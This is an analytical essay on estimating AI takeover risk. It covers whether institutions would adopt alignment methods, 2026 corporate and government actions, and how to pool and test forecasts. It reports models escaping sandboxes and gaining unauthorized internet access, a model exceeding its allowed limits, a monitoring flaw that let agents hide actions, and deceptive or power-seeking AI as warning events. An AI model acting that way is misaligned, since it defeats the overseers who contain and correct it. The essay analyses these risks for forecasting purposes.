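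Both chains gave lower probabilities than her direct estimates. If she accepts both, her probability of a mediocre future has to rise from 36% to well over 40% to keep the total at 100%, although she hasn't thought of any new reason to expect one. She should therefore estimate mediocre futures separately too. If she still believes 36%, and hasn't changed her mind about permanent human rule or whether advanced AI arrives, the two chains together are about eight percentage points too low.

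## Whether institutions would use a workable technical solution

The forecaster's chain of probabilities for an AI takeover included a 40% chance that developers deploy a system with dangerous goals. That could happen because no technical solution exists or because developers don't use one that does. More research would help with the first problem, while the second calls for laws, agreements or different incentives.

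Getting from those two probabilities to the probability of success, which here means that no AI takeover happens, takes two more numbers, because a method can fail even when people adopt it and the world can get lucky without one. The four are

- r, the probability that a workable route exists in time, before anyone builds a system dangerous enough to need it;
- a, the probability that the developers and governments that matter adopt the route if it exists;
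- s, the probability of success if they adopt it;
- l, the probability of success otherwise.

Together they give

P(success) = r·a·s + (1 − r·a)·l.

Take the invented values r = 0.8, a = 0.5, s = 0.9 and l = 0.2. The chance that a route exists and people adopt it is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, so

P(success) = 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.48.

If scientists were certain to find a route in time, r would rise to 1 and the total to 55%, while if adoption were certain, a would rise to 1 and the total to 76%. Adoption makes the bigger difference partly because it starts lower, and partly because each percentage point of a adds more to the total. The formula can be rewritten as l + r·a·(s − l), so one extra point of a adds 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 points to the chance of success, while one extra point of r adds 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35.

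Using one value of l for every other case is a simplification. Developers who know about a good method may adopt part of it, which is probably better than having no method. Suppose the chance of success is 30% when a good method exists but developers don't adopt it, and 10% when there is none. The total is then 0.36 + 0.4 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 50%, so the simplification makes little difference in this example.

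### Solvable, but probably not solved

An expert might give a 90% chance that researchers will find a workable technical solution and a 25% chance that institutions will adopt it if they do. If she puts the chance of a good outcome at 90% with adoption and 10% otherwise, her overall estimate is 28%. She can sincerely tell one interviewer that alignment is very likely solvable and another that she expects failure, because she thinks researchers will probably find a solution but doubts that institutions will use it.

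Leading figures in existential risk seem to share some of that doubt. Before the Summit on Existential Security in February 2026, the organisers asked attendees to pick up to three fields that should get significantly more resources. Advocacy, policy and governance, corporate advocacy, and US-China relations drew the most support. Only 15% chose technical safety research, which came tenth out of 14 options. This doesn't mean they think the technical problem is nearly solved, because the question was about extra resources, and an attendee who considers technical research vital but already well resourced would have left it out. The attendees were divided on how well alignment is going.

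### Why costly methods are less likely to be used

Nearly every developer would use a safety method that had no drawbacks. Real methods take time, because testing delays a release while rivals catch up. They cost money, because computing power used to check a model can't also train the next one. They can also make a system less useful, because one that stops to ask permission gets less done. As these drawbacks grow, adoption requires a more willing developer or more pressure from a government, so *a* falls.

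Greenblatt's *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025) sorts possible worlds by how much political will there is to deal with the danger, and so by how much time developers can spend on it:

| Plan | Political will | Time for safety work |
|---|---|---|
| A | A strong international agreement mostly ends the race | About ten years |
| B | The US government makes protecting American companies' lead a top national security priority | One to three years |
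| C | The leading company will spend much of its lead on safety, with little government help | Some months |
| D | The leading company doesn't take the danger very seriously, but a small group of its staff does | Almost none |

A forecaster who assigns a probability to each plan's world can work out how a depends on the time the route takes. Suppose she gives 10% to the world of Plan A, 15% to B, 30% to C and 45% to D. These values are invented, not Greenblatt's. If the route takes four months, the first three worlds have time for it and a is at most 55%. If it takes a year, only the first two have time and a drops to 25%. If it takes five years, a is 10%. With the earlier values for r, s and l, the chance of success falls from 51% to 34% to 26%, even though the route is equally likely to exist and works equally well in all three cases.

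She can get an overall risk of takeover from the same plans. If she puts the risk at 10% under Plan A, 15% under B, 25% under C and 50% under D, again invented values, the weighted total is

0.10 × 10% + 0.15 × 15% + 0.30 × 25% + 0.45 × 50% ≈ 33%.

Plan D accounts for more than two-thirds of the total. A campaign that moved ten points of probability from Plan D to Plan A would lower the total by four points, to 29%, without any scientific advance.

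The same precaution can also slow research more as AI models get faster. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, describes how AI companies are handing their own research over to AI agents. The slowest stage of a research process limits its speed, and that stage is increasingly a human one. Anthropic has reported that sessions with its Claude models spend around 80% of their time waiting for a person. In a session of 100 minutes, that leaves 20 minutes of work, so cutting out the person would make it five times as fast. If a new model works twice as fast and the person doesn't, the session takes 90 minutes, of which 10 are work. A rule that a human must approve each step would then prevent a ninefold speedup instead of a fivefold one.

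Those factors are upper limits, since a company can run many sessions side by side and people may have left some open. But the direction is right, and competition makes it worse. The companies expect an early lead could become permanent once AI models help build their successors, which makes every month spent on safety look harder to justify just when that work may matter most.

### What experts think action is worth

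*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a Delphi study of 272 experts, asked about two scenarios for the next five years. Under "business as usual", organisations and governments add no new measures against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make practical and cost-effective efforts to reduce them. In the experts' estimates, the number of risks with a more than 10% chance of catastrophic harm falls from 18 in the first scenario to five in the second.

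| Risk | Chance of catastrophic harm by 2030, business as usual | With pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18% | 11% |
| AI misalignment | about 17% | 9% |
| Competition between developers | 16.6% | 7% |

The other two risks that stayed above 10% were environmental harm, and inequality and unemployment.

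These figures cover any outcome with at least a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or comparable harm to things like democracy and privacy, so none of them is a probability of existential catastrophe. FRI's tournament used a threshold for deaths about 800 times higher. Readers also can't add up the figures for the 24 risks, because one disaster could count under several of them.

The difference between the columns is more informative than either column alone. The same experts applied the same loose threshold to both, so the threshold can't explain the difference. They expected modest, affordable measures to cut the five risks in the table by roughly 40% to 60%. Even a reader who thinks a million deaths is far too low a threshold can learn from this that most of the panel didn't consider disaster inevitable or action pointless.

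It is unclear how much of the drop to believe. The researchers described the measures only briefly, so one expert may have pictured a few audits and another a licensing system. Risks that were rated high could also fall further than those rated low. Hardly anyone who has just rated a risk will rate it higher once told that governments are making an effort, so some reduction was almost guaranteed. The experts didn't assess whether any particular measure would work.

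They also gave no probability that the efforts would happen (*a* in the formula). A reader who puts it at 50% would get a 13% probability of catastrophic harm from misalignment (0.5 × 9% + 0.5 × 17%).

The experts' views on responsibility give some reason for a low estimate of the probability that institutions would use a workable technical solution. They held developers of general-purpose AI and governments most responsible for nearly all the risks. But *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* points out that a developer who slows down bears the whole burden while everyone shares the benefit, and that competition tempts developers to press governments for weaker rules. Developers and governments may therefore fail together, even though each is supposed to make up for the other's failures.

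### Four views of where the difficulty lies

Much of the disagreement about AI risk arises because people worry about different variables in the formula. The values below are invented to illustrate each view, and the last column shows the result if adoption were certain.

| View | r | a | s | l | Success | Success if a = 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present methods offer no workable route | 5% | 50% | 90% | 2% | 4% | 6% |
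| A route is likely, but political will is short | 80% | 20% | 90% | 10% | 23% | 74% |
| Institutions will react after warning events | 80% | 50% | 90% | 20% | 48% | 76% |
| Current methods and ordinary incentives are enough | 90% | 90% | 90% | 70% | 86% | 88% |

Adoption matters a great deal to people in the middle two rows. It matters very little to people in the first row, who think there will be almost nothing to adopt, or to people in the last row, who expect things to go well regardless.

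Yudkowsky and Soares hold the first view. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that developers grow AI systems through training instead of designing them, so nobody can choose or check the goals a system ends up with, and that there would be no second try after a mistake with superintelligence. Pistillo and colleagues quote a leader at one AI company who concedes part of this, saying that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree". They also report that standard tests recently failed to distinguish ordinary models from ones that researchers had deliberately trained to be misaligned. That result matters for s as well as r, since a company that can't tell the difference may believe it has adopted a working method when it hasn't.

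Still, r depends on whether a solution exists in time, and a problem that is unsolved now may be solved later. This is why Yudkowsky and Soares put so much effort into politics even though they think there is nothing worth adopting yet. They want an international ban on building superintelligence, and a ban that lasted for decades would give researchers far longer to find a solution. In their case, political will would raise r before it could raise a.

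People who hold the second view also want time, but are more hopeful about what researchers would do with it. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* argues that developers need enough time at each stage to make sure the next generation of AI won't destroy humanity, even if AI systems do most of the alignment research. Daniel Kokotajlo's team has described a slowdown that it recommends but doesn't forecast. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, their scenario has the United States and China agree to a deal that each can verify, spend a cautious decade on alignment, and reach superintelligence in 2040. The economy still roughly doubles every year, and by the mid-2030s only 8% of Americans have paid jobs. If even a slowdown would change life this much, governments would have to keep to the deal through great upheaval, which is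 a fair reason to think a is low.

The best argument for optimism is that alignment may require little effort. In *Success without dignity*, Holden Karnofsky finds it plausible that aligning AI systems of roughly human ability is easy or even trivial, though he finds it equally plausible that it's extremely hard. If it is easy, aligned systems could greatly outnumber misaligned ones and help deal with later problems. Developers would also have a strong commercial reason to align their systems, since few customers will pay for an agent that breaks into other people's computers. Researchers at Anthropic have described a plan that relies on existing techniques. They would audit a model several times during training, using many methods each time. If they saw signs of misalignment, they would look for the cause, go back to an earlier version and try again. If they kept failing in the same way,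 they would change plans and explain why alignment looked intractable.

A company could follow this plan without waiting for a treaty, which is a major advantage. But the plan fails if the audits miss the problem. Customers wouldn't catch it, because they punish only the faults they can see, and a system that behaved well until it was strong enough to seize power would look like an excellent product.

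Karnofsky also treats the technical problem as the first of two. The second is that even after some developers know how to build safe systems, someone else might deploy a dangerous one. If five developers could each deploy a dangerous system, and each has an independent 90% chance of adopting the safe method instead, the chance that all five adopt it is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. A person can therefore think each developer is likely to adopt the safe method and still give a moderate value to *a*.

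People who expect institutions to react to warning events think that a will change. Suppose there is a 60% chance of a frightening but survivable AI disaster while there is still time to act. If adoption has a 70% chance after such a disaster and 20% without one, then

a = 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.5.

Some of FRI's panelists expected smaller disasters to work this way. One summit attendee thought the response to such a shock would depend heavily on what people had prepared beforehand, and wanted to start preparing now. This view fails if the warning never comes or comes too late. But it can be tested earlier than the others, and there were several warnings in 2026.

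### What companies did in 2026

In February, Anthropic rewrote its main safety policy and dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Anthropic's defenders can argue that a careful company that stops alone just gives the lead to a less careful one. That argument is serious, and it is also the reason to expect little from voluntary action when a safety method would slow a company down. Where Greenblatt's plans need a company to use its lead for safety work, a company without a lead couldn't follow them.

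OpenAI has paused training twice after models got past its security controls. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that in August the company paused training of its most advanced models and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. In September, OpenAI paused again after another research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. It had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments, fixed the flaws they found and resumed training on 1 October after an 11-day pause, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI also shelved a model it had planned to release in October because in internal tests it didn't reliably stay within the limits of what it was allowed to do, according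 to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

OpenAI's 11-day pause in training shows that a leading company can give up time or revenue for safety. But almost any leading company could pause for 11 days without losing its lead, and OpenAI itself decided when it was safe to start again. The evaluation groups METR and Redwood Research reported in October that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system. One would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups hadn't verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

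Pistillo and colleagues report that in the September incident, OpenAI's monitoring system flagged the model's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but it took 2.5 hours to shut the run down. That was apparently fast enough for the models of 2026, but a more capable system could do far more in that time.

In September, Amodei published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and other company leaders have also called for slower progress, but their companies kept handing over research to AI. The share of Anthropic's AI research that Claude "leads", meaning it does most of a task while people supervise and approve, rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Pistillo and colleagues estimate that people at the leading companies review less than 0.01% of what their AI agents do.

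People behave this way when each wants everyone to slow down and nobody wants to go first, so it isn't necessarily hypocrisy. If that is the reason, the calls suggest that companies might accept a rule that bound all of them, but they are much weaker evidence of what any company would do by itself.

Outsiders would need to see whether the companies kept to such a rule, and at present they often can't. Companies choose when to release information on the automation of their research, and each uses its own measures. In November, METR published the most extensive independent assessment so far, which covered Anthropic, but most of the decisive evidence was redacted. A planned check of how much computing power goes to safety was also dropped partway through the assessment.

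### What governments did

*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that none of the eleven US bills had reached the House floor by mid-September, including one that would require advanced AI developers to report incidents and submit to outside audits. In the Senate, Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal were pressing their leaders for a vote on their own AI bill, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026).

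On 29 September the White House and six companies signed a voluntary agreement instead, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It is one page long, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Each company promises four layers of protection:

1. controls that monitor models during training and use, in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats;
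2. an internal team that checks whether the controls work and fixes them if they don't;
3. an outside auditor who tests the same thing independently;
4. an independent committee of the board that reads the audits and enforces repairs.

On paper, this resembles the safety system of a bank or an airline, and it would improve on what some companies had. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it covers only the companies that signed, and Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that it has no formal means of enforcement.

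The signatories have since agreed on deadlines, so it is possible to check whether they follow through. By 31 December 2026 they are to form the internal teams, hire the auditors and announce how they will put the controls in place, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Minimum standards for the controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have their board committees meet by then. If a company missed such easy deadlines, that would be a strong reason to lower a. Meeting them would be a weaker reason to raise it, because hiring an auditor is much easier than delaying a model when the auditor objects.

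The federal government has also worked against binding rules. In February the White House told the leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a bill requiring large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. A Utah House committee had passed the bill without dissent, but it died in the state Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Its Republican author still went on to unseat a state senator with 69.5% of the primary vote.

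The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill in the US House, shows that even a binding law could strengthen oversight in some ways and weaken it in others. It would let the Secretary of Commerce issue emergency orders but bar states from setting their own rules on transparency, audits and incident reports. One of its sponsors published an explanation in November under which stricter state laws would survive. Whether the act makes institutions more likely to use a workable technical solution will depend partly on which interpretation prevails.

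Democrats won majorities in both houses of Congress in November. In one exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). This is not clear evidence of a mandate to regulate AI, because the question combined AI with data centres. Voters also passed more than 40 local measures against data centres, and someone angry about electricity prices may have no opinion on alignment. Both parties have members who support rules for the most advanced models, but Trump can veto whatever Congress passes. In *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) expect that states may move faster.

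The year was moderately encouraging for people who rely on warning events. Within months of the summer's incidents there were two pauses, an accord, a federal investigation of the leading companies and an election in which AI mattered. The incidents killed nobody, and a worse one would presumably have brought a stronger reaction. But nearly everything that changed was quick, inexpensive or voluntary. The year is decent evidence that institutions would adopt a method that delayed work by days or weeks. It is weak evidence about whether they would adopt one that delayed work by years, and Anthropic's dropped pledge is some evidence that they would not.

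### The odds of a first government restriction

In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel the narrower question of when the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert gave a 25% chance by 2028, 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2034. The superforecasters' median for 2030 was also 50%.

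Those who expected an early restriction pointed out that Anthropic had voluntarily held back its Mythos model, which they took as a sign that dangerous capabilities had arrived. They also noted that the EU would gain new powers in August 2026. Others thought companies' restraint would replace government action, and that governments usually regulate how people use a product instead of blocking its release.

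Two days after the survey closed, before the forecast was published, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to two of its models. The order didn't count toward the forecast because both models had already been released. So the 50% is the probability of government intervention before a model's release, not of any government intervention.

The forecast is best read as the chance that governments take a first step, not as *a* in the formula. One government delaying one model for a month over its hacking capabilities would be enough for a yes, but that is much less than making every leading developer adopt an expensive alignment method. Developers could also adopt a cheap method without any government restrictions.

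Events since June give reasons for both more and less hope that governments will act. The Hugging Face attack in July and the incidents that followed gave them more reason to do so, while the accord strengthened the argument that voluntary promises will crowd out rules. But even a panel that had become somewhat more hopeful might expect the first step to come late. According to Pistillo and colleagues, AI companies expect AI agents to start building their successors without human involvement between 2027 and 2028, and the median expert saw only a one-in-four chance that any of the three governments would have restricted a release by then.

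## How to combine estimates and test them

A reader who has collected several people's estimates may want to combine them into one, which forecasters call pooling. Suppose five people give 1%, 5%, 10%, 25% and 90% for the same event by the same date. The median is 10%. The mean is

(1 + 5 + 10 + 25 + 90) ÷ 5 ≈ 26%.

A third method is to take the geometric mean of the odds. Convert each probability to odds, multiply the five together, take the fifth root because there are five, and convert the result back to a probability:

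1/99 × 5/95 × 10/90 × 25/75 × 90/10 ≈ 0.000177

0.000177^(1/5) ≈ 0.178

0.178 ÷ 1.178 ≈ 15%.

Averaging the logarithms of the odds gives the same answer, so statisticians also call this logarithmic pooling. The three methods respond very differently when one person's answer changes:

| Method | Original five | If the 1% were 0.01% | If the 90% were 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 10% | 10% | 10% |
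| Mean | 26% | 26% | 28% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 15% | 7% | 22% |

### What each method assumes

The median depends only on the middle answer. This helps if the extreme answers may be careless or dishonest, but it loses information if the person at one end knows something the others don't.

The mean is correct if exactly one of the five has the right picture of the world and each is equally likely to be that person. The 90% estimate contributes 18 of the mean's 26 percentage points.

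The geometric mean of odds suits people who differ in how strong they think the evidence is. It gives a change from 1% to 0.1% about the same weight as a change from 50% to 91%, because both change the odds by a factor of about ten. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) works out when the method is exactly right for two forecasters. These cases include when both are repeating the same evidence and when their estimates come from two samples of equal size that should be averaged.

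With this method, a single answer of zero makes the pooled probability zero, whatever the other answers are. Tiny probabilities also affect the result strongly, and the ones people give depend heavily on whether the question asks for a percentage or for "1 in X".

The pooled probabilities of separate outcomes may also not add up correctly. *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives an example in which exactly one of three events must happen. Three experts each give 50% to a different event and 25% to each of the other two. Pooling the odds gives each event 32.5%, a total of 97.5%, while averaging the probabilities gives each a third. A forecaster can rescale the results to 100%, but if they pool "takeover" and "permanent dictatorship" separately, the sum may still not match the pooled answer for "either".

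### Which method does best on ordinary questions

*Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model* (Satopää, Baron and colleagues, 2014) compared ways to combine forecasts from more than 1,300 people on 69 geopolitical questions. The geometric mean of odds did better than the mean or the median, and a version that pushed the result further from 50% did best. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) also says that logarithmic pooling typically beats the mean on real data.

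The advantage of the geometric mean of odds over other averages can be small. On about 850 resolved yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, the average Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.130 for the geometric mean of odds, 0.134 for the median and 0.138 for the mean. Giving more weight to recent forecasts improved each score by more than 0.01, so it mattered more than the choice of method.

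Extremizing means pushing the pooled result further from the middle. People do this because forecasters may hold different pieces of evidence, and *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (Satopää and Ungar, 2015) shows that a weighted average doesn't add those pieces together. Suppose two people both start at 50%, and separate evidence takes each of them to 80%, or odds of 4 to 1. Someone with both pieces of evidence should have odds of 16 to 1, or 94%, but any weighted average of the two estimates is still 80%.

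Extremizing can produce large errors for rare events. Suppose two people each say 5%. If both started at 1% and found separate evidence of danger, the combined probability is about 22%. If both started at 50% and found separate evidence of safety, it is about 0.3%. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017) therefore says that a pooling method should include the probability people started from. Nobody knows the right starting probability for an AI catastrophe, so extremizing such estimates is hard to justify.

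For five honest answers to the same question, the geometric mean of odds is a reasonable default, but none of these tests covered anything like human extinction. Most of the difference between 10%, 15% and 26% comes from how much weight each formula gives the 90% answer. Asking the person who gave that answer why they are so worried will probably help more than choosing a formula. Anyone who publishes a pooled estimate should also publish the five answers.

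### What pooling cannot repair

One person could give all five numbers, assigning 1% to extinction within ten years, 5% to extinction at any time, 10% to an AI takeover by 2060, 25% to a takeover at any time and 90% to a future far worse than the best possible one. Pooling these answers would still give 15%, but that would not be the probability of any event, and the answers would differ only because the questions did. This can only be fixed by asking everyone again about the same outcome and deadline.

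People who rely on the same source can shift the combined estimate without adding information. Suppose three colleagues of the person who said 25% join the group and copy her answer. The median of the eight answers is now 25% instead of 10%, and the geometric mean of odds rises from 15% to 18%. The mean barely moves, but only because it was already close to 25%.

Safety researchers who have read the same reports and argued with the same friends may share a mistake, even if each reasons carefully and nobody copies anyone else's number. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* finds that the more information forecasters share, the weaker the case for extremizing, and that sometimes the pooled forecast should be made less extreme. An organiser can ask people which arguments and sources influenced them most and give less weight to each member of a group with similar influences, but how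 much less is a guess.

### How the tournament's forecasters scored

Checking people's other forecasts might be a better way to decide whose estimates deserve weight. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, which FRI released in September 2025, did this for the 169 participants in the 2022 tournament. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers.

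Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* reports that only 0.18 standard deviations separated the most accurate group of participants from the least accurate, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Educated members of the public did far worse, scoring at about the 3rd percentile of participants.

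Individual participants failed to beat two very simple rules, which were to predict no change and to continue the current trend. Many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, which favours such rules. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. The median was still only weakly better than predicting no change, and it didn't beat continuing the trend.

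Both groups badly underestimated how well AI would perform. The table shows the probabilities they had given to the actual results on three language model tests and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
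| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the mathematics olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts were less surprised, but perhaps only because they expect more of new technology in general. On climate technology, both groups were too optimistic, and the experts were further off. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median expert had forecast $3.50 and the median superforecaster $4.50.

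Short-run accuracy has not shown whose view of extinction to trust, though the tournament's organisers had hoped it would. Correlations between participants' accuracy and their estimates of the various long-run risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. This is only weak evidence that no link exists, because there were just 38 questions and few of them were about AI. But the results so far don't show that either the worried side or the relaxed side forecasts better.

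More forecasts can be checked in 2030, including one on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%.

### The record on AI progress since then

The Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel has continued to underestimate AI. In November and December 2025, the median expert on the panel forecast that AI's best score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, would be 14% for 2026 and 33% for the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 soon scored 33%, according to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, so AI had reached the 2030 forecast before the panel's forecasts were published.

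One reader pointed out that the test had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, while the four best earlier models each solved about one and together solved three. The reader is right that the jump looks larger than it was, but the median expert had still expected about two correct answers a year later.

In April and May 2026, the panel forecast METR's 80% time horizon, which is how long a software task would take a skilled person if a model succeeds at tasks of that length 80% of the time. The best model had a time horizon of 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year and the median superforecaster 3.5. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that on 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model. That left almost eight months for AI to gain the 20 minutes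 or so needed to reach the median forecasts, though it doesn't prove them wrong.

People who expect fast progress have done better on tests like these. At the end of 2024 and the start of 2025, 421 people, mostly readers of a newsletter about AI, predicted what would happen in 2025. Half expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that it would lead to an extremely bad outcome. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compared their median forecasts with what happened:

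| What they forecast for 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's biggest problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

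So forecasters don't always underestimate AI. These forecasters were nearly right about how well it would do at mathematics and overestimated how well it would fix software. But even they expected only about half the actual revenue, and they gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of the danger that its models help people make biological or similar weapons, which OpenAI then did. They also expected the public to worry more than it did. That mistake matters to anyone who counts on public alarm to make governments act, although voters showed more concern about AI in 2026.

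Those who expected HLMI by 2030 did no better overall than those who expected it later.

### Why a capability surprise does not settle the direction

If experts have underestimated AI's abilities, they may have underestimated its benefits as well as its dangers. In LEAP's forecasts, faster progress comes with a higher risk of catastrophe but also, as the Forecasting Research Institute found in its survey on benefits, with longer lives and greater wealth.

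Suppose a forecaster gives a 40% chance that someone builds advanced AI by 2040. If that happens, she sees a 30% chance of flourishing and a 20% chance of catastrophe. If it doesn't, she gives them 5% and 1%. Overall,

P(flourishing) = 0.4 × 30% + 0.6 × 5% = 15%

P(catastrophe) = 0.4 × 20% + 0.6 × 1% ≈ 9%.

Then AI progresses much faster than she expected, and she raises the 40% to 80%. If nothing else changes, flourishing rises to 25% and catastrophe to 16%. Both go up because she now thinks a world without advanced AI is less likely.

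The surprise may also change her view of the likely effects of advanced AI. If she thinks people will have too little time to prepare, she might move ten percentage points from flourishing to catastrophe in the world with advanced AI. Her overall estimates would then be 17% for flourishing and 24% for catastrophe. If she thinks the new systems will be very good at safety research, she might move ten points the other way, making the estimates 33% and 8%. She would then be slightly less worried about catastrophe than before, despite having badly underestimated AI. She needs evidence about control, institutions and the time available to know which way to move, and a test score provides very little of it.

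Between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, LEAP's members raised their average forecast of AI's importance by 2040. On the Technological Richter Scale, where credit cards are level 7, electricity is level 8 and agriculture is level 9, the average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters. The scale measures how much a technology changes society, for good or ill. In the later survey, 57.5% of the experts and 69.8% of the superforecasters expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over twenty years, so forecasters can expect AI to matter more and still be optimistic about it.

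### What people can check along the way

Sarma and colleagues say that forecasters of advanced AI lack resolved forecasts to judge themselves by. Forecasts of smaller, earlier events can partly serve this purpose.

Some harms already have official statistics. The FBI reported nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime in 2025, about twice as much as in 2022. For 2028, the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected $35 billion if AI progress is slow and $50 billion if it is rapid. The panel's forecasts also imply about a 16% chance that AI causes a disaster with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2031. By comparing both forecasts with what happens, forecasters can learn whether they tend to expect too much harm or too little.

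These events are weaker evidence about extinction. If faulty software in an electrical grid kills 60 people, that shows carelessness but barely affects the probability that AI systems will seek power. Fraud may double because criminals have better tools, even if every AI system does exactly what its user asks.

Warning events, such as an AI system resisting shutdown outside a test, bear more directly on loss of control. McCaslin and colleagues asked eight sceptical superforecasters and eleven worried experts how various events would change their probability that AI causes human extinction by 2100. The superforecasters' initial estimates averaged 0.25% and the experts' averaged 16.8%. For each group, the table shows the average factor by which each event would multiply a person's estimate.

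| Event | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems stop many people from voting, moving freely or using their money, by 2030 | 13.4 | 1.9 |
| After a costly incident, developers or experts conclude that a leading company's AI was deceptive, by 2030 | 3.2 | 1.1 |
| Developers have to shut down an expensive AI that seeks power, by 2050 | 2.4 | 1.4 |
| An AI passes a well-known version of the Turing test, by 2030 | 1.1 | 0.8 |

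Learning whether AI had passed a famous milestone like the Turing test would hardly change anyone's estimate. The questions that came out of McCaslin and colleagues' interviews were much more informative. Among questions with answers by 2030, they were on average nine times as informative to superforecasters as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting sites.

The 13.4 should be interpreted with caution because the superforecasters gave that event a 16% chance on average, and an event with a 16% chance can multiply a risk by at most 1 ÷ 0.16, or about 6. Unless their answers were inconsistent, the higher average must come from people who thought the event much less likely. With so few participants, the ranking of events is more useful than the exact factors.

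People can only learn from a warning event if they agree beforehand on what counts as one. Under the power-seeking question, an event counts only if developers try to disable or destroy an AI that cost more than $5 million. OpenAI paused training after the escapes of 2026, but forecasters could disagree about whether the pause qualifies.

It also helps to agree on what a result would mean before seeing it. In a pilot with FRI, METR (2025) gave eight experts and ten superforecasters hypothetical test results and asked how much AI progress would speed up and society would change if those results came in. Sarma and colleagues want governments to decide in advance which developments would trigger a review of their plans, such as AI completing several-week software projects without help or substantially automating more than half of AI research. Both examples indicate how fast AI is advancing,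 so a forecaster of good outcomes also needs indicators of safety and benefit, such as whether outside auditors can find faults that researchers have deliberately planted in a model.

### How far to move after a warning

Bayes' rule shows how much new evidence should change the odds of a view. The new odds are the old odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the view is true than if it is false.

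Suppose a forecaster gives 10% to a pessimistic view, on which advanced AI will be very hard to control. Her odds are 1 to 9. She thinks that a certain warning event has a 60% chance of happening by 2030 if this view is right and a 20% chance if it is wrong, so the likelihood ratio is 3. If the event happens, then

new odds = 1/9 × 3 = 1/3,

which is a probability of 25%.

Imagining 100 worlds gives the same answer. The pessimistic view is right in ten of them, and the event happens in six of those ten. The event also happens in 18 of the other 90. The pessimistic view is therefore right in six of the 24 worlds where the event happens, or a quarter.

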